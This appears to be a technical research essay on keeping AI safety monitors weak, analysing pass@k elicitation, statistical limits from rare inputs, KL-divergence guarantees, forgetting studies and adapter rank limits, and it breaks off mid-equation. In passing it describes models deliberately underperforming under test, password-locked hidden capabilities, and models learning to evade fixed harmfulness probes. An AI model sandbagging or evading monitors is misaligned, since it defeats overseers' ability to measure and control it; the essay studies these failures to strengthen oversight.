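A base model with q of 0.02 has a pass@5 of about 10%, so most testers would conclude that it can't do the task, even though its pass@100 is 87%. If training raises q to 0.30, pass@5 rises to 83%, and a test with five attempts makes an ability the base model already had look new.

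More attempts also make a model more likely to get a question right by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Repeated sampling is informative only when a correct answer is hard to guess, as with a working program, or when someone also checks the reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

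Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. The answer affects how well findings about the base model apply to a monitor trained this way. If training only makes the model use existing abilities more often, sampling the base model many times should reveal most of what the monitor could do after training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that training mostly changes how often a model uses each way of reasoning. It compares base models with versions trained on problems whose answers a program can check, across several model families, training methods and benchmarks. The base models already had all the ways of reasoning that the trained models used. On some problems, the base model could find a correct solution that the trained model no longer found. In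 such cases, the base model does better when given many attempts, even though the trained model does better on a single attempt.

This might happen because the model learns from its own attempts, and if none of its attempts at a problem is correct, there is no success to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this account of standard training, but argues that a curriculum, which controls what problems the model sees and when, can take it beyond what the base model could do. As evidence of a new ability, the paper proposes that the trained model solves problems that the base model fails when given the same large number of attempts.

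That evidence can't completely settle the question. A base model that fails 1,000 times might succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and training could have made that rare success common. Under Li and Liu's definition of elicitation, the same gain can therefore count as a new capability if the base model is allowed few attempts, but as an existing one if it is allowed more.

I don't think developers should rely on the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing, because the 2025 result concerns standard methods and other ways of training may behave differently.

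A monitor is also usually rewarded for its verdicts, while these papers tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. Neither paper gives direct evidence about whether rewarding verdicts improves an untested ability such as hacking. The practical course is to plot pass@k for the monitor and the base model on the dangerous tasks, with as many attempts as the developer can run.

### Rare inputs

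A test that finds no change at all still leaves room for rare ones. Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from the monitor's normal work and finds no harmful change on any of them. If such changes really occur at a rate p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

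If a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds no harmful changes, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a monitor that reads 200,000 transcripts a day could go wrong on 600 of them. To lower this limit to one in a million, the developer would need to test about three million prompts and find no harmful changes.

This guarantee holds with a stated probability for a stated distribution, and only if the prompts are a random sample from that distribution. It also assumes that the developer would recognise a harmful change. It doesn't apply to prompts chosen by an attacker, who will look for the rare input that works. Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models are an extreme example, because a random sample of prompts would almost never contain the password.

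A model might also detect that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, and equal scores can't rule this out. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) classes this behavior as deception.

### Small changes that add up

Developers retrain monitors as attacks and policies change, and comparing each version only with the one it replaces can miss increases that add up over several updates. Suppose the margin is 2 points and each of five updates adds 1 point to the monitor's hacking score. With enough test items, every update can pass, but the fifth version scores 5 points above the base model. If the developer compared each version with the frozen base model instead, the second version would be at the margin and would have only a 5% chance of passing.

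Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates it with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care, each tested only against the one before. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated repeated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Policies that controlled it still approved most of the useful updates.

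*A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin for a new migraine drug partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. Those trials may be many years old, and repeating them may be unethical. By contrast, a developer who has kept the base model's weights can rerun that model whenever a new version is ready, though this takes some computing time.

Repeated testing remains a risk even when every version is compared with the base model. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidate monitors, each of which is really 2 points better at hacking than the base model, and tests each on fresh items. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same items is also a problem, because the developer may gradually select monitors that happen to do well on those items. The developer can avoid both problems by using one set of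 items to choose a single candidate, then testing it once on a set that played no part in the choice.

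## What does a small KL divergence on held-out text establish?

Capability tests cover only tasks that someone has written and can grade. KL divergence needs no answer key because it compares the probabilities that the base model and the adapted monitor give to their outputs. If it is small enough over whole responses, no score of those responses can have changed much on average, including scores nobody has thought of. But the divergence must be much smaller than most per-token figures suggest, and the guarantee applies only to the kind of prompts the developer used to measure it.

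### A two-word example

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

For each outcome x, we take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, multiply it by P(x), and add the results. The sum is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give a result in nats.

Suppose that a model can complete "This command is" with only two words. The base model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "risky" 0.1, and the adapted monitor gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The forward KL, KL(base || adapted), is

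0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats

and the reverse KL, KL(adapted || base), is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311 nats

Forward KL weights each word by how often the base model produces it, and reverse KL by how often the monitor does. The choice matters most for behaviour that one of the models almost never shows. If training raises the probability of "risky" from 0.001 to 0.1, the forward KL is 0.10 nats and the reverse KL is 0.37. If training lowers it from 0.1 to 0.001, the values swap. Reverse KL is more useful to a developer who trusts a monitor because it is weak, since that developer is worried about new behaviour.

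### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the KL divergence of one model's responses from another's is a sum over token positions. Each term is the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, averaged over the earlier tokens that the first model would write. If each term is 0.001 nats and the response has 1,000 tokens, the divergence over the whole response is 1 nat.

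The same sum works for a model that runs commands and reads their output. Only the tokens that the model writes add to the divergence, because a command has the same effect whichever model issues it.

Developers can report the divergence per token or per response, and the two figures may rank monitors differently. In Davion and Rui's experiments, the average response length of the 27 adapters ranged from 5 to 622 tokens. The adapter with the largest reverse KL per token, 4.10 nats, had responses of about 5 tokens and a reverse KL of 20.6 nats per response. One of the adapters with the smallest, 0.016 nats per token, still had 7.1 nats per response, over an average of 601 tokens. (The figures don't multiply exactly because Davion and Rui averaged within each prompt first.) Across all the adapters, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.15.

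### How to estimate it

Nobody can calculate the divergence between two language models' responses exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. Developers estimate it by scoring fixed text with both models or by sampling responses from one model and scoring them with both.

Scoring fixed text takes little compute and is easy to repeat. The developer runs both models on the same text and, at each position, compares their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison is exact, but what the total means depends on who wrote the text. The total estimates the forward KL if the developer sampled the text from the base model, and the reverse KL if they sampled it from the monitor. If people or a third model wrote the text, the total estimates neither and measures only how much the two models disagree on that text.

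To estimate the reverse KL by sampling, the developer has the monitor answer held-out prompts, computes the logarithm of the ratio of the monitor's probability for each response to the base model's, and averages the results. This average approaches the true value as the number of samples grows, but it is noisy. In the two-word example, each "safe" contributes −0.405 and each "risky" contributes +1.386. A sample of three words has a 22% chance of being all "safe", which would make the estimate negative even though KL divergence can't be negative.

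Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose sampling responses but computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token. The resulting estimate can't be negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It takes little extra arithmetic because the models calculate those probabilities anyway. They tested the method by estimating the divergence between GPT-2, an old and small language model, and a version of it trained to write favourable film reviews. With one sampled review for each of 512 prompts, both methods gave 6.76 nats on average, but the new method reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

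Many software libraries use a third estimator, which adds a correction term to keep every estimate positive. In the same experiment it gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large spread came from rare samples, often unfavourable reviews, that the original model considered far more probable than the trained one did. By contrast, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that the corrected estimate was more accurate than the simple average, so its reliability must depend on the pair of models. Amini and colleagues' method avoids this risk.

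To estimate the reverse KL, it is better to sample from the monitor than to reuse the base model's responses. A developer who has only the base model's responses could in principle weight each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) warns that such weights make estimates very noisy for long sequences. If the monitor gives every token in a 1,000-token response 2% more probability than the base model does, that response gets a weight of about 400 million.

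Davion and Rui's protocol is a good example to follow in most respects. For each held-out prompt, they saved one response from the trained model and one from the base model, then scored each response with both models over the full vocabulary. Their main measure is the reverse KL along the trained model's response, so the direction of the divergence matches the model that wrote the text. They report it per token and per response, along with the average response length.

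Its main weakness for this purpose is that both models always chose the most likely token, so the figures describe one response per prompt rather than an average over everything the trained model might write. A developer who wants the guarantee below has to sample responses instead, preferably several per prompt.

### What the guarantee says

Suppose someone gives every response a score between 0 and 1, for correctness, harmfulness or anything else. On any prompt, the average scores of the two models can differ by no more than the total variation between their distributions of responses, which in turn can't exceed the square root of half the KL divergence:

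|average monitor score − average base score| ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

Training moves probability from some responses to others, and the total variation is the amount moved, which is 0.3 in the two-word example. The average score can change by at most this amount. It changes by the full amount when every response that lost probability scores 0 and every response that gained it scores 1. Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence to put an upper limit on the total variation. It works with either direction of KL, so the developer can use the smaller one. In the example, the forward KL gives a limit of 0.34 and the reverse KL gives 0.39.

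The developer can put the average KL over the measured prompts into the formula to get an upper limit on the average change in score on those prompts. For example, if the average KL is 0.02 nats per response, the score changes by at most 10 percentage points on average.

Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a theorem of this kind to explain why models that stay close to their base models forget less. Their limit, √(2 KL), is twice as large as it needs to be because their proof adds the probability gained by some responses to the probability lost by others, which counts the same shift twice. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) proves the tighter limit, √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, the looser limit rules out only changes above 20 points, and from 0.5 nats upwards it rules out nothing.

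Pinsker's inequality becomes useless at 2 nats, where its upper bound on total variation reaches 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that another bound, √(1 − e^(−KL)), is tighter above 1.594 nats. This bound stays below 1 but approaches it quickly. The smallest divergence per response among Davion and Rui's adapters was 3.6 nats, and even if we treat this as an exact KL divergence, the bound rules out only changes above 98.6 percentage points.

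When the divergence really is small, this guarantee is stronger than a capability test. A test of hacking supports a conclusion only about the tasks and marking scheme that the testers chose. If the reverse KL is 0.02 nats per response on a set of hacking prompts, then the two models' average scores on those prompts are within 10 points of each other, however the responses are marked. The developer doesn't need to know which part of hacking to look for, or to have anyone mark the answers.

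The developer must measure the divergence with the same sampling settings the monitor will use. The guarantee fails if the developer measures with ordinary sampling and then has the monitor always choose its most likely token. In the earlier example, training changed the probability of "7" from 0.49 to 0.51, which raised the score from zero to 100% even though the divergence was only 0.0008 nats.

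### A sharper limit on success rates

Often the score is just success or failure, and the developer knows roughly how often the base model succeeds. There is then a tighter limit. Sorting responses into successes and failures throws information away, and as *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2016) explains, this can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. The divergence between the two success rates therefore can't exceed the divergence between the full responses:

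KL(adapted || base) ≥ q ln(q / p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here p is the base model's success rate and q is the monitor's. No formula gives the highest possible q, but a computer can find it by trying values. For forward KL, p and q swap places on the right-hand side. The inequality also holds for average rates and average KL over many prompts, and for tasks with partial credit, by a result described in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017).

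The table shows how high the monitor's success rate could be if the base model succeeds 5% of the time.

| KL per response (nats) | Limit from √(KL / 2) | Limit if this is reverse KL | Limit if this is forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 17% | 21% |
| 1 | 76% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. If that is reverse KL, it is enough for success to rise from 5% to about 56%. If it is forward KL, success could reach about 71%. To keep the reverse KL of a 1,000-token response at 0.02 nats, which limits success to about 10%, the developer would need an average of 0.00002 nats per token. A monitor that reasons for 10,000 tokens would have to stay within 0.000002 nats per token.

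These limits can be reached. If training multiplies the probability of every successful response by 11.1 and of every failed response by 0.47, and changes nothing else, the success rate rises from 5% to 56% and the reverse KL is 1 nat. No other change could achieve the same gain with less divergence.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the corresponding result for perfect success. Among all distributions that always succeed, the closest to the original in reverse KL is the one obtained by sampling from the original model and discarding the failures. Its divergence is −ln p, which is 3.0 nats for a behaviour that appears in 5% of the base model's responses and 6.9 nats for one that appears in 0.1%. The 7.1 nats measured for one of Davion and Rui's adapters would therefore be enough to make a one-in-a-thousand behaviour certain.

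Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a reward for success leads to the closest successful distribution that the model can represent. A developer therefore shouldn't expect real gains on the trained task to fall far below the limit. Training a monitor on verdicts doesn't reward it for getting better at hacking, so its actual gain in hacking ability could be much smaller than the limit. The guarantee still holds, because it is only an upper limit on the gain.

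A large divergence doesn't imply a large gain either. One of Davion and Rui's adapters, trained on mathematics, diverged from the base model by 40.4 nats per response, yet its accuracy on similar problems changed by only 0.1 points. Another raised its accuracy on logic problems from 42.4% to 91.9%. For sampled answers, that gain requires a divergence of only 0.55 nats, but the adapter's was 20.6. Much of the difference probably came from the form of the answers, since this adapter wrote about five tokens and the base model's answers were of quite different lengths. If a monitor has learned to be brief, its divergence may therefore be too large to give a useful limit on its gain in ability, even if it has gained no dangerous ability.

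*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, proves that the success-rate limit is never looser than the general limit, Pinsker's inequality, and is much tighter when the success rate is small. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the reverse KL is 0.02 nats, the monitor can succeed at most 10% of the time under Pinsker's inequality, but at most 1.2% under the success-rate limit.

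Even a 1.2% success rate may be too high if the monitor can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.1% gives about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 1.2% gives about 70%. The divergence adds up over attempts just as it does over tokens, so 0.02 nats for a single response becomes 2 nats for 100 responses.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee from a small KL divergence applies only to prompts like those the developer measured. Two models can agree on every ordinary prompt and behave quite differently on others, as with Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models. A developer could easily choose the wrong held-out text for a monitor with instruction training like Martin and Roger's. The divergence would be small on held-out examples from the instruction dataset, but that would be little evidence about the divergence on transcripts of agents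 or requests for working attacks.

The developer can extend the guarantee somewhat if they know how the prompts will change. KL divergence is never negative, so if no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common in use as it was in the sample, the average divergence can be at most ten times as large. An average of 0.002 nats in the sample would then mean an average of at most 0.02 nats in use. This reasoning gives no limit for prompts that never appeared in the sample.

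Even with suitable prompts, held-out text can also miss drift if its responses are ones that neither model would write. Suppose that both models always begin their answers to a hacking question with "To", but the base model continues with "protect yourself" and the monitor with "break in". A developer scores both models on an expert's written answer, which begins with "The". The models agree at the first token, and once they are given "The", they may agree at every later token too. The measured divergence is then zero, although the two models would give entirely different answers. Measuring the divergence on responses sampled from the monitor would reveal the difference at the second token.

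Another problem is estimation error. An estimate from a finite sample may be lower than the true divergence, and the usual margin of error isn't a strict guarantee, because a single rare response can have an enormous ratio of probabilities. If the developer wants a limit with a stated probability, it is easier to estimate the total variation directly. The monitor writes one response to each randomly chosen prompt, and the developer averages

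max(0, 1 − base model's probability of the response / monitor's probability of the response)

Each of these values lies between 0 and 1, so no single response can change the average much. With 10,000 prompts, the true total variation exceeds the estimate by more than 1.2 percentage points in at most 5% of samples. If the estimate is 5%, the developer can state with 95% confidence that no average score has changed by more than 6.2 percentage points on prompts of this kind. But harmless changes of wording also count, and in a long response they can easily push the total variation close to 1.

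The guarantee also covers only what the two models write now, not what someone could train them to do. A developer who fine-tunes a copy of each model for a capability test can also measure the divergence between the copies, but that result covers only the demonstrations used.

### Rare changes disappear in an average

An average KL divergence can be tiny even though the monitor behaves completely differently on a few prompts. Suppose that training changes the monitor's response by 50 nats on one prompt in 100,000 and leaves all its other responses alone. A change of 50 nats is enough to make certain something that the base model would practically never write. Yet it adds only

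50 / 100,000 = 0.0005 nats

to the average.

A sample will usually miss it altogether. The probability that 10,000 random prompts include none of the affected ones is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so in about nine cases out of ten, the developer would measure a divergence of exactly zero. By the 3/n rule for harmful changes, they would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. A monitor that reads 200,000 transcripts a day would meet about two such prompts daily.

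The guarantee about the average still holds. Changes on one prompt in 100,000 can't move an average score by more than a thousandth of a percentage point. But a developer who relies on a monitor to stop a single catastrophic action also cares about the worst prompt, so they should report the largest divergences in the sample and read the responses that produced them.

Averaging can also hide changes in a whole subject. If the average reverse KL is 0.02 nats per response and 1% of the prompts are about hacking, all the divergence could fall on those prompts, at 2 nats each. If the base model succeeds on 5% of them, the monitor could succeed on 82%. As with capability tests, hacking needs its own prompts and its own limit.

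## Does KL divergence predict lost abilities in practice?

A KL divergence that is too large for a guarantee may still be useful if it predicts how training has changed a model's abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it predicts forgetting. Later experiments found weaker relationships or none. All of these experiments concern lost abilities, so they are more relevant to whether a monitor stays useful than to whether it stays weak.

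### Forgetting in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce answers from larger models such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and earned a reward of 1 for each correct one. They used both methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained dozens of versions with different settings. They added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

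Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the training. These test common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic knowledge (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left these scores almost unchanged. Supervised training could not reach similar accuracy on the new task without losing old abilities. The losses were worst when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in the benchmark scores. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

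Forgetting followed the forward KL on prompts from the new task, and a quadratic curve in the KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. Developers could therefore estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks, which for a language model could be almost anything. For a monitor, the new task is giving verdicts, so the developer would measure the KL on transcripts like those in training.

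### A small network that reads digits

Reinforcement learning on a language model takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a much smaller experiment, ParityMNIST. They taught a three-layer network to classify pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The digit task only requires telling even from odd, so any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of a 4.

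The network can therefore solve the task in many ways, some much further from its starting point than others. Suppose it initially gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18, and the odd digits a total of 0.1. Reinforcement learning rewards every even digit equally, so it might end with 0.198 on each even digit and a total of 0.01 on the odd digits. The forward KL is then 0.14 nats. Supervised training that labels every even picture "0" might end with 0.95 on "0", 0.01 on each of the other even digits and a total of 0.01 on the odd digits. Its forward KL is 2.0 nats, although both networks are right 99% of the time.

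In this experiment, the KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to other measures of change:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by its importance for the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most it can stretch any vector) | 0.58 |
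| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Weight change, L1 (the sum of all absolute changes) | 0.34 |

All these figures come from the small network, and Shenfeld and colleagues give no such table for language models. The gap between the two directions of KL is too small to be a strong reason for preferring one. The weight measures were much worse at predicting forgetting, since some large weight changes caused none and some small ones caused it. Limiting the size of weight changes also does not usefully limit how far behaviour can change.

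The 0.96 comes from about 500 trained networks per method, but many of these are checkpoints from the same training runs. Longer training tends to raise both KL and forgetting, so part of the relationship could arise even if KL itself had no effect. A further experiment gives better evidence that KL matters. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct set of labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions, and used these labels for supervised training. The resulting network forgot less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning. Another network, which learned from labels produced by a network trained with reinforcement learning, forgot about as little as its teacher. The choice of labels therefore mattered more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old abilities.

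### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely. The model already gave these answers with reasonable probability, so each step changes it only a little. Supervised training can push the model toward an answer it would almost never have written, even if its own answer was just as good.

Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it usually pushes the model away from its wrong answers. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on chemistry. Reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers stayed about as close to the base model as ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that used both right and wrong answers, all from outside the model, behaved like supervised training. So the divergence stayed small because the model trained on its own samples.

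Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

The base model's own correct answers form the closest distribution to it that always succeeds, but the samples still have to be fresh. Chen and colleagues had each model write five answers per question before training, then trained it on the correct ones for two epochs (passes through the data). On instruction-following prompts, Llama 3.2 1B ended up with a forward KL of 52.4 nats, compared with 2.6 after reinforcement learning, probably because it memorised those particular answers instead of learning the distribution they came from. When they collected new answers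 at the start of every epoch, Qwen models forgot little or nothing.

This matters for any developer who copies Martin and Roger's instruction training, because the original model wrote those answers in advance too. Martin and Roger used far more examples, which should make memorisation less of a problem, but the developer should still measure the divergence.

### Weaker results in other experiments

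Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether KL predicts forgetting. Across 18 trained models, the correlation between forward KL and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52. A linear fit therefore accounts for 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues found by fitting a curve.

Much of this disagreement seems to come from combining different tasks. Chen and colleagues trained two small models in three ways on each of three tasks. On Countdown, which requires reaching a target number by arithmetic, the KL was at least 15 times as large as for the same model and method on the other two tasks, but the forgetting wasn't. Within each task, the correlation between KL and forgetting, calculated from their figures, is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown. Each correlation rests on only six models and is high largely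 because the models trained by reinforcement learning had both a small KL and little forgetting.

KL divergence can fail to predict lost abilities even on a single task. After supervised training on general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had a KL of 3.0 nats and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on the same questions, Llama 3.2 1B had a higher KL of 4.1 nats but lost only 0.3 points. A developer therefore can't assume that a level of KL found safe in an experiment on one model will be safe for another.

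The results are more mixed when a model learns new facts from documents. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained models on invented news stories and on biomedical documents. They compared the KL per token on the training documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics. On the news stories, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, one was 0.39, but the other three were between −0.40 and −0.55, meaning that more divergence went with less forgetting in those three cases.

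Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that each of these correlations rests on six trained models. With that few, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.81 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the eight is. The most negative ones are hard to reconcile with a strong positive relationship, but the set-up also differs in that neither the base model nor the trained model wrote the documents. The divergence on them may therefore be a poor guide to what either model would write in answer to a question.

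In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions, first with supervised training and then with reinforcement learning. The final model diverged further from the base model than the supervised one did, but kept more of its earlier abilities. They measured the KL on prompts from the old tasks, not the new one, which may also explain this result. In addition, the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, not the base model. They made the comparison on only one base model, so it is a counterexample to a general law but doesn't show how often the law fails.

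Some experiments may also produce too little forgetting for KL divergence to predict. Davion and Rui trained all 27 of their adapters on the model's own samples, and average accuracy on the five other benchmarks never changed by more than 3.0 points. The rank correlation between reverse KL and the change in accuracy was −0.48 per response and −0.19 per token. In both cases more divergence went with lower accuracy, as expected, but the per-token correlation is small enough to be chance. Response length therefore affects how well the divergence predicts losses, as well as how large it looks.

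KL also doesn't show which abilities a monitor has lost. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models mostly lost what they had learned late in training. Across seven abilities, the gain during a model's original instruction training correlated with the loss after fine-tuning on news, at between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for a fourth. Instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most. A monitor needs to follow instructions, and needs to understand code if it watches coding agents, so these are good abilities to test first.

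KL divergence seems most useful for comparing monitors made from the same base model for the same task. If one of ten candidates diverges five times as much as the others on similar responses, the developer has reason to test it first for lost abilities, but candidates with small divergences still need testing.

### Penalties, anchors and thresholds

If larger divergence tends to mean more forgetting, a developer can try to keep it small during training. The usual method is to add it to the loss:

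total loss = task loss + β × KL

where β sets how much each nat of divergence costs. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead subtracts β × KL(adapted || base) from the average reward.

A penalty puts a price on divergence, and training will pay that price if the reward is large enough. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and that β is 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used. By the formula in Li and Liu's account, the optimal model multiplies the probability of a correct answer by exp(1/0.05), about 485 million, before rescaling. An answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts would then appear 99.8% of the time. The reverse KL is 13.8 nats, which costs 0.69 in penalty for a gain of almost 1 in reward. (In practice, training might never find such a rare answer.)

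This penalty implies a loose limit on divergence. The reward can't rise by more than 1, so once the divergence exceeds 1/β, or 20 nats per response, the model scores worse overall than it did before training. Lowering that limit to 0.02 nats would require a β of 50, and the best possible training would then raise a 5% success rate only to 5.1%.

Penalties have a mixed record. When Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the news stories, its mathematics score fell from 49.9 to 24.5. With a penalty of β = 0.1, which they describe as relatively strong, it still fell to 27.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-following score fell from 85.3 to 68.1 without the penalty and to 64.9 with it. The penalty worked much better on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept almost all of its mathematics score.

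Some developers apply the KL penalty only to text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. This is called a KL anchor. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes using one while training models to be less harmful. The model wrote answers, probes scored its activations for harmfulness, and training changed a LoRA adapter to lower those scores. The loss also included β times the forward KL on a fixed pool of answers to ordinary instructions.

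The models' scores in general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following stayed roughly constant. Their answers became much less harmful when the researchers kept updating the probes, but with fixed probes the models learned to evade them and kept giving harmful answers. The constant scores are encouraging, but they alone don't show that the anchor preserved these abilities, since training the adapter might have done little damage without it.

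An anchor also lets the model change on other text, as intended here. Before training, one model explained how to make a bomb when asked. Afterwards, it treated the same request as a cooking question and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. If a developer anchors a monitor on ordinary instructions, the monitor's answers to hacking prompts could change just as much.

As a second safeguard, the researchers chose the final model only from versions that kept at least 95% of the original's average score on the three general tests. They excluded any lower-scoring version, even if it was much less harmful.

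A developer can set a hard threshold for KL in the same way. They measure the divergence on held-out prompts at regular intervals, stop when it passes, say, 0.02 nats per response, and keep the last version below that level. Unlike a penalty, the threshold limits divergence however much the task performance would improve. As with capability tests, the developer should then measure the chosen version again on fresh prompts.

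Such a strict threshold can't apply to the monitor's verdicts. If the base model is undecided on a transcript and the monitor learns to give the right verdict with 90% confidence, the forward KL on that one token is already 0.51 nats. The developer would have to apply the threshold only to other kinds of prompts and let the verdicts change.

### Gains in ability

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted models that learn new skills without losing old ones, but that result is not reassuring for a developer who trusts a monitor because it is weak. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Countdown by 60.4 points, while its average on other tasks rose by half a point. A developer who checked only for forgetting would have found nothing wrong, which would have been the worst outcome if the new skill had been hacking.

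Training can also improve abilities that it doesn't target. After Padmanabhan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the news stories, its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 47.4 to 53.9. With the KL penalty, it still rose to 53.6. The model had scored 56.5 before its instruction training, so Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning partly returned it to that earlier state. If so, fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had. The same could happen to a monitor if the examined base model scored poorly on a dangerous task only because its last stage of training had suppressed the ability.

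Measuring KL on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues recommend, is also less informative for a monitor that answers with one token. Their digit network could solve its task in many ways, and KL distinguished solutions that stayed close to the original network from those that didn't. The monitor's verdict, by contrast, has only one correct answer. If the base model gives "1" and "0" equal probability, every monitor that gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 has a forward KL of 1.6 nats on that transcript, however else training has changed it. The developer would need to measure the divergence on longer responses, such as summaries of the same transcripts.

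None of these studies tested whether KL predicts gains in dangerous abilities. To find out, researchers could train many monitors from one base model, measure each monitor's divergence from that model on several kinds of prompts, and then test for abilities such as hacking, using the same amount of elicitation for each monitor.

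## Does a limit on rank or weight size limit what the model can do?

Limits on the weight change are the easiest to check because nobody has to choose prompts, sample responses or mark answers. The shapes of A and B give an adapter's maximum rank. Standard software computes the size of the change, usually as its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

Rank and size describe the weights, but a developer wants to know about behaviour. A limit on rank guarantees very little about behaviour. A limit on size gives a real guarantee when training changes only the last layer, but the guarantee weakens so fast with depth that it is useless for a whole language model. There is some evidence that both limits reduce forgetting.

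Rounding can hide an adapter's low rank. Developers often add the adapter into the model's weights and round the result to 16 bits. If an auditor then subtracts the base model's weights, the rounding errors give the difference full rank. The auditor should ask for the adapter's matrices, A and B, separately, or ignore directions in which the difference is no larger than rounding error.

### Reversing every verdict with rank one

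A rank-32 change AB to a matrix with 4,096 columns has no effect on inputs that lie in a 4,064-dimensional subspace. But most real inputs also have some component in the other 32 dimensions, and the change can stretch that component by any amount, because multiplying AB by a thousand doesn't alter its rank.

An example shows how much a change of rank one can do. The last matrix of a language model, W, has a row for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies that token's row by the final activations h, and a higher score means a higher probability. Let w_i be the row for "yes" and w_j the row for "no". We can exchange the two rows by adding a single matrix:

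W′ = W + (e_i − e_j)(w_j − w_i)ᵀ

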